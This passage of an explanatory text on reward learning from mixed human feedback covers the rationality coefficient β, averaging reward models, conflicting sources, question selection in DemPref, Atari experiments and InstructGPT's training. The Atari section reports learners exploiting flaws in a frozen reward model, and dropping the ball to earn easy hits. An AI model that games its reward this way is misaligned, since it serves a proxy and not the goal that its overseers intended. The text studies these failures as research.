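which is a probability of 62%. If the robot assumes a β of 1 for the comparisons, the odds become e^(2 − 3) = e^−1, or about 0.37. The probability of A falls to 27%, and the robot now favours B on the basis of the same four pieces of feedback. If it assumes a β of 1 for the demonstration as well, the probability falls to 12%.

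The exponents show why β is a weight: each piece of evidence enters the sum multiplied by its β. (The teacher's reliability, C, does the same job in Advise. For options one unit apart, a C of 0.8 corresponds to a β of about 1.39.)

In this example, doubling the weight on the comparisons' penalty would have the same effect as doubling their β, but in general the two differ. A penalty weight of 10 counts each answer ten times, whereas a β of 10 counts it once but treats it as very reliable.

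The nurse in the hospital example said that the courtyard was better than the ward. If the importance of quiet, w, is 1, the two routes tie, so this answer has a likelihood of 0.5 at any β. If w is 3, the likelihood can't exceed 1, so the answer can shift the odds between these two values of w by at most 2 to 1, however high β is. With β at 1, a penalty weight of 10 would shift them by about 1,000 to 1. β is therefore a better place than the penalty weight to record how careful people are.

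*MAVRL* claims to need no hand-set weights between kinds of feedback, but a likelihood based on the exponential formula still contains a β that somebody has to set or estimate.

### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

Most researchers assume a value for β, as *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes, and many leave it out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should measure β separately for each kind of feedback, because steering a robot is often harder than comparing two recordings.

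They calibrate β by telling a person which reward to pursue, collecting feedback, and picking the β that makes this feedback most likely. When the person chooses from fixed sets of options, this β makes the average reward the formula predicts equal to the average reward the person's choices earned.

The test used a 10 × 10 grid whose tiles had four colours, each with its own reward. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops. Twenty pieces of calibration feedback were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. The system then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the simulated people were erratic, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value.

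Overestimating β did the most damage, because it makes a mistake count heavily against the true reward. Suppose w is really 3 and the nurse demonstrates the lobby route by mistake. The likelihood of that demonstration under the true weight is 0.27 if the robot assumes a β of 1, but only 0.007 if it assumes 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this likelihood is at most exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much worse the choice was than the best option.

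Underestimating β makes the robot less certain than it could be. In the tests, this made the estimated reward values less accurate but hardly affected the resulting behaviour. If the person never makes a mistake, each answer to a comparison has a likelihood of at least one half under the true reward, so it can at most double the odds against that reward. The paper claims to prove something stronger, that the true reward is then a most likely explanation whatever β the robot assumes, but there is a counterexample. If w were 1.5, a flawless nurse would prefer the courtyard to the ward, yet a weight of 3 would explain that answer better at every β above zero, because it puts the two routes further apart in reward.

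Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when one can't measure β. This advice is less safe if the robot also uses β to decide what to ask. In one test, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. Using the wrong values to choose questions was a major source of error, because the robot underestimated how reliable comparisons were. In another test, the true values were 1 or lower, with demonstrations the most reliable, but the robot assumed 10 for every kind. There, the values it used to interpret the answers mattered more than the values it used to choose questions.

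A fitted β can also limit the harm from some systematic biases. A lower β reduces the influence of a biased source, though it does not correct the bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moment of an experience. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. But fitting β did not help with demonstrators who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

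The researchers then tried the method with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. They fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the system chose which of the two kinds of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). The 35 pooled trials include several from each person, which are not independent, so these p-values may overstate the evidence.

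Calibration also requires people to adopt someone else's goal. The alternative is to estimate β and the unknown reward together. Feedback determines only their product, so the overall scale stays unknown. But if two sources pursue the same reward, we can still estimate the ratio of their βs from their data, and this ratio determines their relative weights. However, someone who makes the same mistake every time will look reliable.

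β can differ between people as well as between kinds of feedback. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that almost all deployed systems assume a single teacher, although annotators and researchers in three well-known language-model projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Suppose half the answers come from someone who never errs and half from someone who clicks at random. The pooled answers are right 75% of the time on easy and hard pairs alike. No single β predicts this, because the formula implies more mistakes on harder pairs. With separate values, the random clicker gets a β of zero and no influence. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the designer knows each teacher's β in advance, while Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from the teachers' comparisons.

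### Averaging separately trained reward models

Training one reward model per kind of feedback avoids writing a joint likelihood, but the models' outputs are in different units. Suppose people rate 50-step clips from 1 to 10, and a model learns step rewards that add up to those ratings. Each step then gets between 0.02 and 0.2 on average. If people had rated the clips from 10 to 100, the same opinions would have produced rewards ten times as large, with ten times the influence on a plain average. A model fitted to comparisons has no natural unit at all. (Developers face the same problem when they add several rewards together in language-model training.)

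The usual remedy is to standardise each model's output by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every model a similar influence, regardless of how reliable it is. If a model has learned almost nothing and its output barely varies, standardising amplifies that output until it varies as much as the others. Subtracting a mean from every step can also change whether finishing an episode earns more reward than prolonging it, as the constant c did in the corridor. And if the mean and standard deviation are updated during training, the same step can earn a different reward later on.

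Before averaging two reward models, a designer may want to check whether they really disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues describe EPIC, a measure Gleave and colleagues devised for this. EPIC removes potential-based additions and differences in scale from both rewards, then measures the distance between what remains. It can mislead when the comparison includes physically impossible moves.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested averaging on a larger scale. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description is a score for a group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference is a judgment of which of two such groups is better. They used ten environments, six with simulated bodies learning to move, one with a robot arm and three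 with driving. For each environment, they used 10,000 segments of 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptive kinds, and trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback.

To simulate mistakes, they added noise to the true reward before generating ratings, comparisons and descriptions, so clips with similar rewards were the most likely to end up in the wrong order. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded states and actions. They call the noise level β, so a high β means unreliable feedback. In the two environments they examined most closely, agreement with the true reward fell most for models trained on ratings and comparisons as noise increased, and less for those trained on descriptions. Models trained on demonstrations agreed less with the true reward from the start, but noise changed them less.

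The policies trained on these reward models often performed surprisingly well despite the noise. Moderate noise even improved some policies, particularly those trained with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the reward models from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar clips. Their ranking of the six kinds of feedback depends on how they matched noise levels across kinds, and real people may make quite different mistakes.

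A reward model's agreement with the true reward also predicted the quality of the resulting policy poorly. In Humanoid, policies came close to expert performance although agreement was relatively low, while in Ant, agreement was high but the policies were mediocre. This is a problem for any scheme that weights reward models by their accuracy.

Metz and colleagues standardised the six models and combined them using either a plain average or one that gave more weight to models with less uncertainty about the current step. Each reward model contained four overlapping sub-models, and its weight was 1 divided by the standard deviation of their predictions. For example, if one model scores a step at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores it at −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the plain average is 0.25 and the weighted average is (2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5)) / 3 = 0.5.

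In HalfCheetah, combining the models matched the best single kind of feedback and clearly beat the average of the single kinds. In Walker2d, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. The authors suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. Another problem is that the estimates measure disagreement among the sub-models, not the reliability of the feedback. If thousands of labels share a mistake, the sub-models will all learn it and agree.

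Leaving a source out may work better than giving it a small weight. In preliminary tests on HalfCheetah, every pair of kinds of feedback that excluded corrections, the worst performer, did better than either kind alone. Mixtures of three kinds also did much better without corrections. But the researchers could identify the worst source because they could score policies with the true reward, which a designer trying to infer the reward does not have.

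### Counting one person's mistake several times

The independence that multiplying likelihoods requires fails when one annotator supplies the demonstrations, comparisons and ratings and has misunderstood the task.

Suppose 80% of annotators understand a task and always answer correctly, while the other 20% misunderstand it and always answer wrongly. Any single answer is right with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If five different annotators give the same answer, the odds multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If one annotator gives five answers that all support the same conclusion, the odds are still 4 to 1, because the first answer already determined the other four. A system that multiplies the likelihoods computes 1,024 to 1 in both cases. Fitting β to the pooled answers of all annotators doesn't help, since 80% of them are right either way.

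Statisticians have a standard correction for averages of correlated data, which gives a rough guide here. If the errors in n answers have a correlation of ρ with one another, the answers are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 1, the five answers count as one. When ρ is 0.5, ten answers count as 1.8. A designer can apply the correction by multiplying the penalty for each answer by 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). A penalty weight is the right tool for this, because the problem is how many times the evidence counts. To estimate ρ, the designer needs several people to judge the same cases.

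Asking the same person for another kind of feedback helps only if the new feedback avoids the original error. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone who misunderstands how the environment responds will give flawed demonstrations, because demonstrating requires planning ahead, but may still judge two finished paths correctly. Someone who misunderstands the goal will make errors in both kinds of feedback.

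### When sources contradict each other

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider what to do when two sources of feedback lead to confident but conflicting conclusions about the reward. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour infers that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. At least one system has a wrong model of how she produces her feedback.

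Multiplying the likelihoods doesn't work here. Every candidate reward makes one of the two sources very improbable, so the product is tiny for all of them. Rescaling the products to add up to one then puts most of the probability on the candidate that fits least badly. This is how the hospital robot became 99.7% sure of a weight that neither the porter nor the night nurse had.

Averaging the two rewards gives a definite answer but hides the disagreement. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest one. Her request suggests that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, but her past bookings suggest the reverse.

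| Flight | Reward from her request | Reward from her past bookings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The average favours the five-hour flight. But each of the four flights is best for some trade-off between the two extremes, so the assistant should ask Alice before booking. Putting a bell curve around the average keeps some uncertainty, but in the version that Krasheninnikov and colleagues test, the width of the curve depends only on how much the designer trusts each source, not on how much the sources disagree.

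Averaging makes more sense when both rewards are correct and belong to different people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of the rewards then leads to an outcome that nobody can improve for one person without making it worse for another. When the two rewards are rival accounts of what one person wants, there may be no conflicting interests to compromise between.

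Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to treat both accounts, and those in between, as possible. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of reward values. It works out how an agent would behave under each reward, collects recordings of both behaviours, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains all the recordings. Repeating this with different proportions of recordings produces a range of plausible rewards.

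This also makes differences of scale matter less. The authors set the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. Of the seven methods they compared, MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to let the reward for toast override the reward for cake.

Following any reward in MIRD's range provably does at least as well, judged by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest, since choosing one of the originals at random also provides it.

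An agent that keeps several rewards open still has to act. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have it choose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ × Impact(s, a)

Impact is how much the action reduces what the agent could still achieve, compared with doing nothing, averaged over the candidate rewards. The designer sets λ, the weight given to avoiding these losses.

Say the agent has dough for either cake or toast, but not both. The right dish is worth 1, and each is equally likely to be right. Making cake now has an expected value of 0.5, but if toast was right, the agent loses nearly 1 in value, so the average impact is nearly 0.5. With λ at 1, making cake scores about zero. Waiting one step and then deciding scores 0.49 at a discount of 0.98, so the agent waits. By the same reasoning, an agent that starts with flour should make the dough, because both dishes need it, and then stop.

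Stopping is useful only if the agent can learn more about what Alice wants; otherwise it will wait forever. The paper tests the cautious choice of actions in a small simulated kitchen but does not test asking questions.

The designer must also decide how wrong the sources could be. Suppose each source gives its favourite dish a value of 3, the other source's favourite 0, and pasta 1. Pasta needs flour and can't be made from dough. If one of the sources is right overall, the agent should make dough. But if each source can be wrong about individual dishes, cake and toast might both be worth nothing, and the agent should save the flour for pasta. MIRD makes the dough and its variant keeps the flour. No method can do both, so the choice depends on which kind of error the designer thinks is more likely.

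Agreement between the sources can also be misleading. If both favour the same bad behaviour, perhaps because they share an annotator, a method that relies on agreement will not request more feedback on it.

Designers can sometimes avoid weighing sources of feedback against each other by using them for different purposes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work that uses one kind of feedback to learn the objective and another to learn safety constraints. No amount of evidence about the objective can then override a constraint, even if the constraint is mistaken.

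## Ordering the stages and choosing what to ask people next

The order of feedback doesn't affect the result when a system multiplies likelihoods, and methods such as *MAVRL* infer one reward from all the feedback jointly, without stages. Order matters when the system has to choose what to show people next, because comparisons need useful clips and an untrained learner produces few of them.

In the hundred-square corridor, the coin-tossing learner reaches the goal about once in 10,100 moves. If the system cuts those moves into clips of 25, about one clip in 400 contains the goal. A person who judged by the task reward alone would call all but one pair of clips in 200 a tie. At 750 answers an hour, that person would give one informative answer every 16 minutes.

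A single demonstration takes 100 moves and covers every square. A learner that copies it even roughly will produce successes and near misses, which a person can easily tell apart. This is the main reason to put demonstrations first. Developers of language models also fine-tune on demonstrations before training a reward model.

### From imitation to comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, built the best-known system of this kind outside language models. It learned nine Atari games without seeing the score. The learner estimates action values with a neural network, and training goes as follows:

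1. An expert plays three to nine episodes of the game.
2. The system trains the policy to imitate the expert, by pushing the value of each action the expert took above the values of the other actions by a fixed margin.
3. The policy plays the game. The system draws 500 random pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long, and an annotator compares the clips in each pair.
4. In one version, the system also pairs each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 labels without asking anyone.
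5. The system fits a reward model to the labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
6. It trains the policy on the demonstrations again, because it can now attach predicted rewards to them.
7. The policy plays 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted reward. The annotator labels new clips, the system updates the reward model, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

The demonstrations influence the system throughout, because it never deletes them from its memory and keeps applying the imitation margin during the loop.

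The clips in step 7 are also chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues had picked pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differed, but Ibarz and colleagues found that this did no better than random choice and slowed training.

### What the Atari games showed

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most runs, a program generated the labels from the game score. The table gives scores for the full schedule, and the scores in the combination column come from runs that used the automatic labels from step 4.

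| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and the real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
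| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations made the most difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert, where a player has to explore a lot before scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, training on comparisons alone made no progress. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, significantly improved performance.

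The demonstrations did harm in Enduro because the expert played badly and the imitation margin held the learner back. Ibarz and colleagues tried fading the margin out during training, which helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so no single schedule suited every game.

In Private Eye, adding comparisons seriously damaged performance unless the system also used the automatic labels. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips end in a tie, and imitation is hard to beat even for a learner that sees the score. Like LEOPARD's rankings, the automatic labels are based on the assumption that the demonstrator is better. This assumption hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had missed the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

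Ibarz and colleagues report in their abstract that their combined method beat pure imitation in seven games. In the results, they report that it won in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and that in six games it won in every condition. In the discussion, they link the figure of seven to about 1,000 comparisons, so seven is the right count when the method has few labels and eight when it has enough.

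Either way the baseline was weak, since imitation is known to do badly on most Atari games. In six of the nine games the combined system still scored below the demonstrator's average, and in Seaquest it scored less than 1% of it. The authors claim better-than-human play only in Pong and Enduro. (By the averages in the table the learner also passed the demonstrator in Breakout, but scores there varied a lot between runs.)

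The claim that demonstrations save human time is easier to defend. Adding them typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The full schedule of labels would take a person about nine hours, whereas the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game at normal playing speed. The time for demonstrations doesn't include learning to play the game or finding someone who can.

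### Human labels and loopholes

Human contractors replaced the program in some runs, and their labels worked about as well in most games. They led to better play in Beamrider but clearly worse play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Random mistakes explain part of this. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of the pairs, which matters little in most games but does serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that they rewarded things that don't affect the score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the learner sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, and the learner became passive. They also favoured clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and it got stuck repeating that behaviour instead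 of exploring further.

The experimenters had told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors seem to have tried to coach the learner, as the dog trainers did. Some of the shortfall may also come from measuring performance by the game's score, because a person who dislikes deaths in Montezuma's Revenge is pursuing a different goal from the score, not making a mistake.

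Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelling stops. They froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new learner on it from scratch. The new learner never did significantly better than the original, even though it had the finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games it exploited flaws in the reward model, and its predicted reward rose while its actual score collapsed.

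In the normal loop, the annotator sees such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and marks it down, so comparisons should continue for as long as the policy trains on the learned reward. How quickly people close the loopholes will depend on how often they label. The program answered after every round, while the contractors answered only about every six hours.

### Choosing the next question

A robot that can ask only fifteen questions has to choose them well, whereas a system that collects thousands of labels can ask about random clips. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for choosing questions called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. The robot uses demonstrations to assign an initial probability to each possible set of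 weights, then updates those probabilities using comparisons.

At each turn, DemPref asks the question Q with the largest expected information gain:

I(Q) = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

Here w stands for the weights and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The first term measures the uncertainty in the robot's prediction of the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be about their answer, given what they want. A good question is therefore one whose answer is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give.

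Recall the hospital robot after the nurse had demonstrated the lobby route, when it gave the values 0, 1 and 3 for the importance of quiet probabilities of 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24. Its possible questions compare as follows:

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Nurse's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard or ward? | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Lobby or ward? | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
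| Lobby or courtyard? | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Lobby or lobby? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An earlier method called volume removal selects questions only by whether their answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same path twice, an absurd question, is always among its best solutions. In practice, the method tends to offer people two options they can hardly tell apart.

DemPref also has a stopping rule. The designer gives each question a cost c(Q), for instance for the person's time, and the robot stops asking when I(Q) − c(Q) is not positive for any question. Suppose c(Q) is 0.2 bits for every question in the hospital example. The robot asks about the courtyard and the ward, and the nurse picks the courtyard. The same question is then the most valuable one to ask next, at 0.32 bits, so the robot would ask it again. This happens because the formula treats repeated answers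 as independent, so the designer should rule out repeats.

The two remaining questions are worth 0.17 and 0.15 bits, so the robot stops. At that point, weights of 1 and 3 are still almost equally likely, though they call for different routes. If the robot could also ask about the silent seven-minute route, that question would be worth 0.73 bits and the robot would continue. How well the stopping rule works therefore depends on the list of questions. In their main tests, Bıyık and colleagues searched through 500,000 random questions.

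They also prove that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it is collected, but questions chosen after it can make use of that information. The proof holds for a single question, or for a robot that plans all its questions together. But DemPref picks one question at a time, and the best next question doesn't always begin the best sequence, so the proof doesn't fully apply to it. The proof also assumes that people would give the same demonstration after seeing what the robot gets wrong. In simulations of both orders on four tasks, putting demonstrations first did consistently better, but by small margins.

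DemPref's formula for the initial belief leaves out the sum over the other paths the person could have shown, a shortcut that needs care. In the hospital example, this would change the probabilities from 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24 to 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. Any noise on the demonstrated route would then count as evidence that the nurse doesn't mind noise, even though the ward would have been noisier. Bıyık and colleagues use a β of 0.02 for most demonstrations, which limits the effect of such errors.

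### How much the chosen questions helped

In simulations, one demonstration and ten questions taught the robot as much as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one helped in driving and landing but hurt with the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give. Several poor demonstrations give the robot a strong but wrong initial belief, which takes more questions to correct.

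Fifteen people then taught a real arm both with Bayesian IRL, using five demonstrations, and with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref and said they would rather use DemPref again (p < 0.05 for both). They did not find it easier (p = 0.297), partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Many struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, which put the five-demonstration method at a disadvantage. That disadvantage may be realistic, since most people can't steer a robot arm well.

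These tests of the value of demonstrations used the older volume-removal questions. A separate study compared those with information-gain questions, with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on the real arm. People answered 15 questions of each type. They rated the information-gain questions as easier (p < 0.005), and on the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that resulted from them (p < 0.05).

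A robot that asks only about what it doesn't know may seem to have learned nothing, even if its questions are good. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) therefore explores questions that also show the person what the robot has learned so far.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can attend to only so much while demonstrating. For example, somebody concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pay no attention to how close it gets to a laptop. The researchers' robot asks about the features that the person's earlier teaching left unclear, and tells the person which features to look at. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and each made the other more effective.

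### Choosing the kind of feedback as well

A robot can also choose between asking for a comparison, a demonstration or a label. The natural extension of DemPref is to pick the request that gives the most information for its cost, but information and cost must first be put on the same scale. A baseline in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) chooses between asking about preferences and requesting a demonstration of a new skill, and it needs a scale factor to make the costs comparable with the gains. If the designer sets that factor badly, the robot will ask for too many demonstrations or too few.

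Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a choice between many formats, including approval, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. Their robot already knows its task and has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way. It groups similar states, samples more heavily from groups where its model of side effects has recently been wrong, and then picks one format f for the whole batch by the highest value of

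ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

where ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that format, C(f) is its cost to them, t is the number of the round, n(f) is how often the format has brought an answer, and ε is a small constant. The square root gives neglected formats a turn.

V(f) is the format's information gain. The goal is to choose the format with the largest gain, but the printed formula divides by V(f). V(f) also starts at zero, so using the formula as printed would mean dividing by zero in the first round. Anyone who reimplements the method will have to resolve both problems first.

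In four simulated environments, the method avoided side effects at least as well as the alternatives, including the approach of Ghosal and colleagues. But in a navigation task, its average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for a robot that knew about all of them in advance. Programs or recorded games supplied the feedback, and the authors assumed it was always accurate. The robot also knew each feedback format's cost and response rate in advance.

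The experiments also show that the rule about demonstrations doesn't always hold. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better when the robot had to push a box, but worse in the room with the vases. This fits the reason for the rule, because the robot in that room could already do its task and didn't need demonstrations to produce behaviour worth judging.

Other systems choose what to ask about or whom to ask. After each episode, the learner in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests approval only for the actions it is least sure about. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose the conversation and the annotator together, because the same question is more useful when a reliable person answers it. The review cautions that researchers have not fully studied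 how accurate these methods' calculations are when the reward model is a deep network.

### What one stage should hand to the next

Two student theses from Delft tested a simpler chain, with programs supplying all the feedback. The first stage was adversarial IRL, which trains a network to tell demonstrations from the learner's behaviour and uses that network's output as the reward. The second stage passed the learned reward and policy to an algorithm that trains on comparisons.

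Bǎtrîneanu (2022), in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training on demonstrations first reduces the number of comparisons needed. In cart pole, training on comparisons alone took 1,400 comparisons to reach an average of 208 points, while 20 perfect demonstrations followed by 10 comparisons reached 425. That is over 99% fewer comparisons, though the thesis gives 93%. But the adversarial stage, which learns from the demonstrations, had already reached almost 500 points during its own training, so the 10 comparisons may have contributed nothing. When the demonstrations were slightly random, the best chain of the two stages scored only 108, even with 1,400 comparisons. In a second task, swinging up a pendulum, chaining the stages saved no comparisons.

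In *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ogurlu (2024) used imperfect cart pole demonstrations that still averaged 474 points. Adding 100 or 300 comparisons after the adversarial stage made the learned reward worse, and a policy trained on the final reward collected only about 160 points. Ogurlu suspects that the adversarial stage found a false reward, which then caused the comparison stage to go wrong.

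These are small experiments on easy tasks, but the same kind of chain also did badly in Brown and colleagues' tests. The successful systems may do better because of what each stage passes to the next. Ibarz and colleagues pass on a policy and keep the demonstrations, and their reward model learns from labels. DemPref passes on a belief that includes uncertainty, so later answers can correct it. The failed chains pass on a single reward with no record of its uncertainty or the evidence for it. A designer who chains stages should pass on the data or the belief, not just the reward.

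### A plan for the corridor

The corridor example can show how all four methods might fit into one system. A sensor at the exit gives the task reward of 10, but the learner has no information about the reward until it gets there, so people can guide its search.

In the demonstration, a person walks right from square 0 to square 2, where the recording stops. The system considers three possible rewards: 10 for leaving by the exit, 10 for reaching square 2, and zero everywhere. With β at 1, inverse reinforcement learning gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.17. The system can't tell from the demonstration whether the exit matters, but a learner that copies it will often reach square 2 and sometimes leave by the exit by accident.

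The system asks the person to compare two clips, one that goes from square 2 through the exit and one that goes from square 1 to square 2 and stops. This question is worth 0.83 bits. If the person prefers the first clip, the exit's probability rises to 0.82. A second question, comparing leaving by the exit with bumping into the wall, is worth 0.25 bits and raises that probability to 0.90. If a question must be worth at least 0.2 bits to be asked, the system stops here, because the best remaining question is worth only 0.18.

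**Reward shaping.** The system computes the best return from each square under each candidate reward, then averages these returns, weighted by its belief in each candidate. This gives squares 0, 1 and 2 potentials of about 7.3, 8.1 and 9.0, and the potential beyond the exit is zero. Steps to the right then earn no shaping reward until the exit. The shaping penalty is 0.7 for bumping into the wall on square 0, 1.5 for stepping left from square 1 and 1.7 for stepping left from square 2, so the learner gets useful information from its first move. Since the potential is fixed, a wrong belief can only slow learning.

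In **policy shaping**, a person labels the learner's moves during practice, on the squares where its choice of move is least certain. The system multiplies the learner's own policy by the policy inferred from those labels, as Advise does.

| Stage | Input | Output | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One or a few demonstrations, a list of candidate rewards, a β for demonstrations | A belief about the reward, and a policy that copies the demonstrations | The learner's own clips include both successes and failures |
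| Learning from comparisons | The belief, clips from the copying policy, a cost per question | A sharper belief | No new question is worth its cost, and the likely rewards agree on the best action in each square |
| Reward shaping | The belief and the task reward | A fixed potential, and a learner that trains on the shaped reward | The learner regularly reaches the exit and collects the task reward |
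| Policy shaping | Labels on uncertain moves, an estimate of the person's reliability | A policy that combines experience with the labels | The learner scores as well under the task reward with the labels switched off |

Each condition may also require the designer to return to an earlier stage. If the questions run out while the likely rewards still lead to different behaviour, the system needs another demonstration or a wider choice of clips. If people keep preferring behaviour that the sensor doesn't reward, the designer has to decide whether their preferences or the sensor's reward should take priority.

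Without a sensor at the exit, the learned reward would have to replace the task reward instead of supplying a potential. Training would then lose the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and people would have to keep comparing clips until training ended.

No one appears to have published a test of all four methods together. Experiments support each stage separately, but the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains. For example, the corridor learner can learn to go right from either the potential or the labels, and once it has learned this from one, the other adds little.

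## Combining signals when training language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. All four methods have counterparts in language model training. Developers usually train the model to copy demonstrations directly instead of inferring a reward from them. They fit reward models to comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues did for robots. They also add several rewards together, which resembles reward shaping, except that they want the added rewards to change which policy is best. The usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model is a form of policy shaping.

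The signals also come from different sources. People write demonstrations and compare answers, other AI models can grade answers, and programs can check them.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, then reinforcement learning

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the historical pattern. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it from GPT-3, a model trained to continue text. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback, and training had three stages:

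1. The contractors wrote model answers. The team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of a penalised reward.

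For a prompt x and an answer y, the penalised reward is

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from stage 1. If the model now writes an answer ten times as often as the reference policy would, that answer costs it β ln 10, or 2.3β. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. (It is not the rationality coefficient, which happens to have the same letter.)

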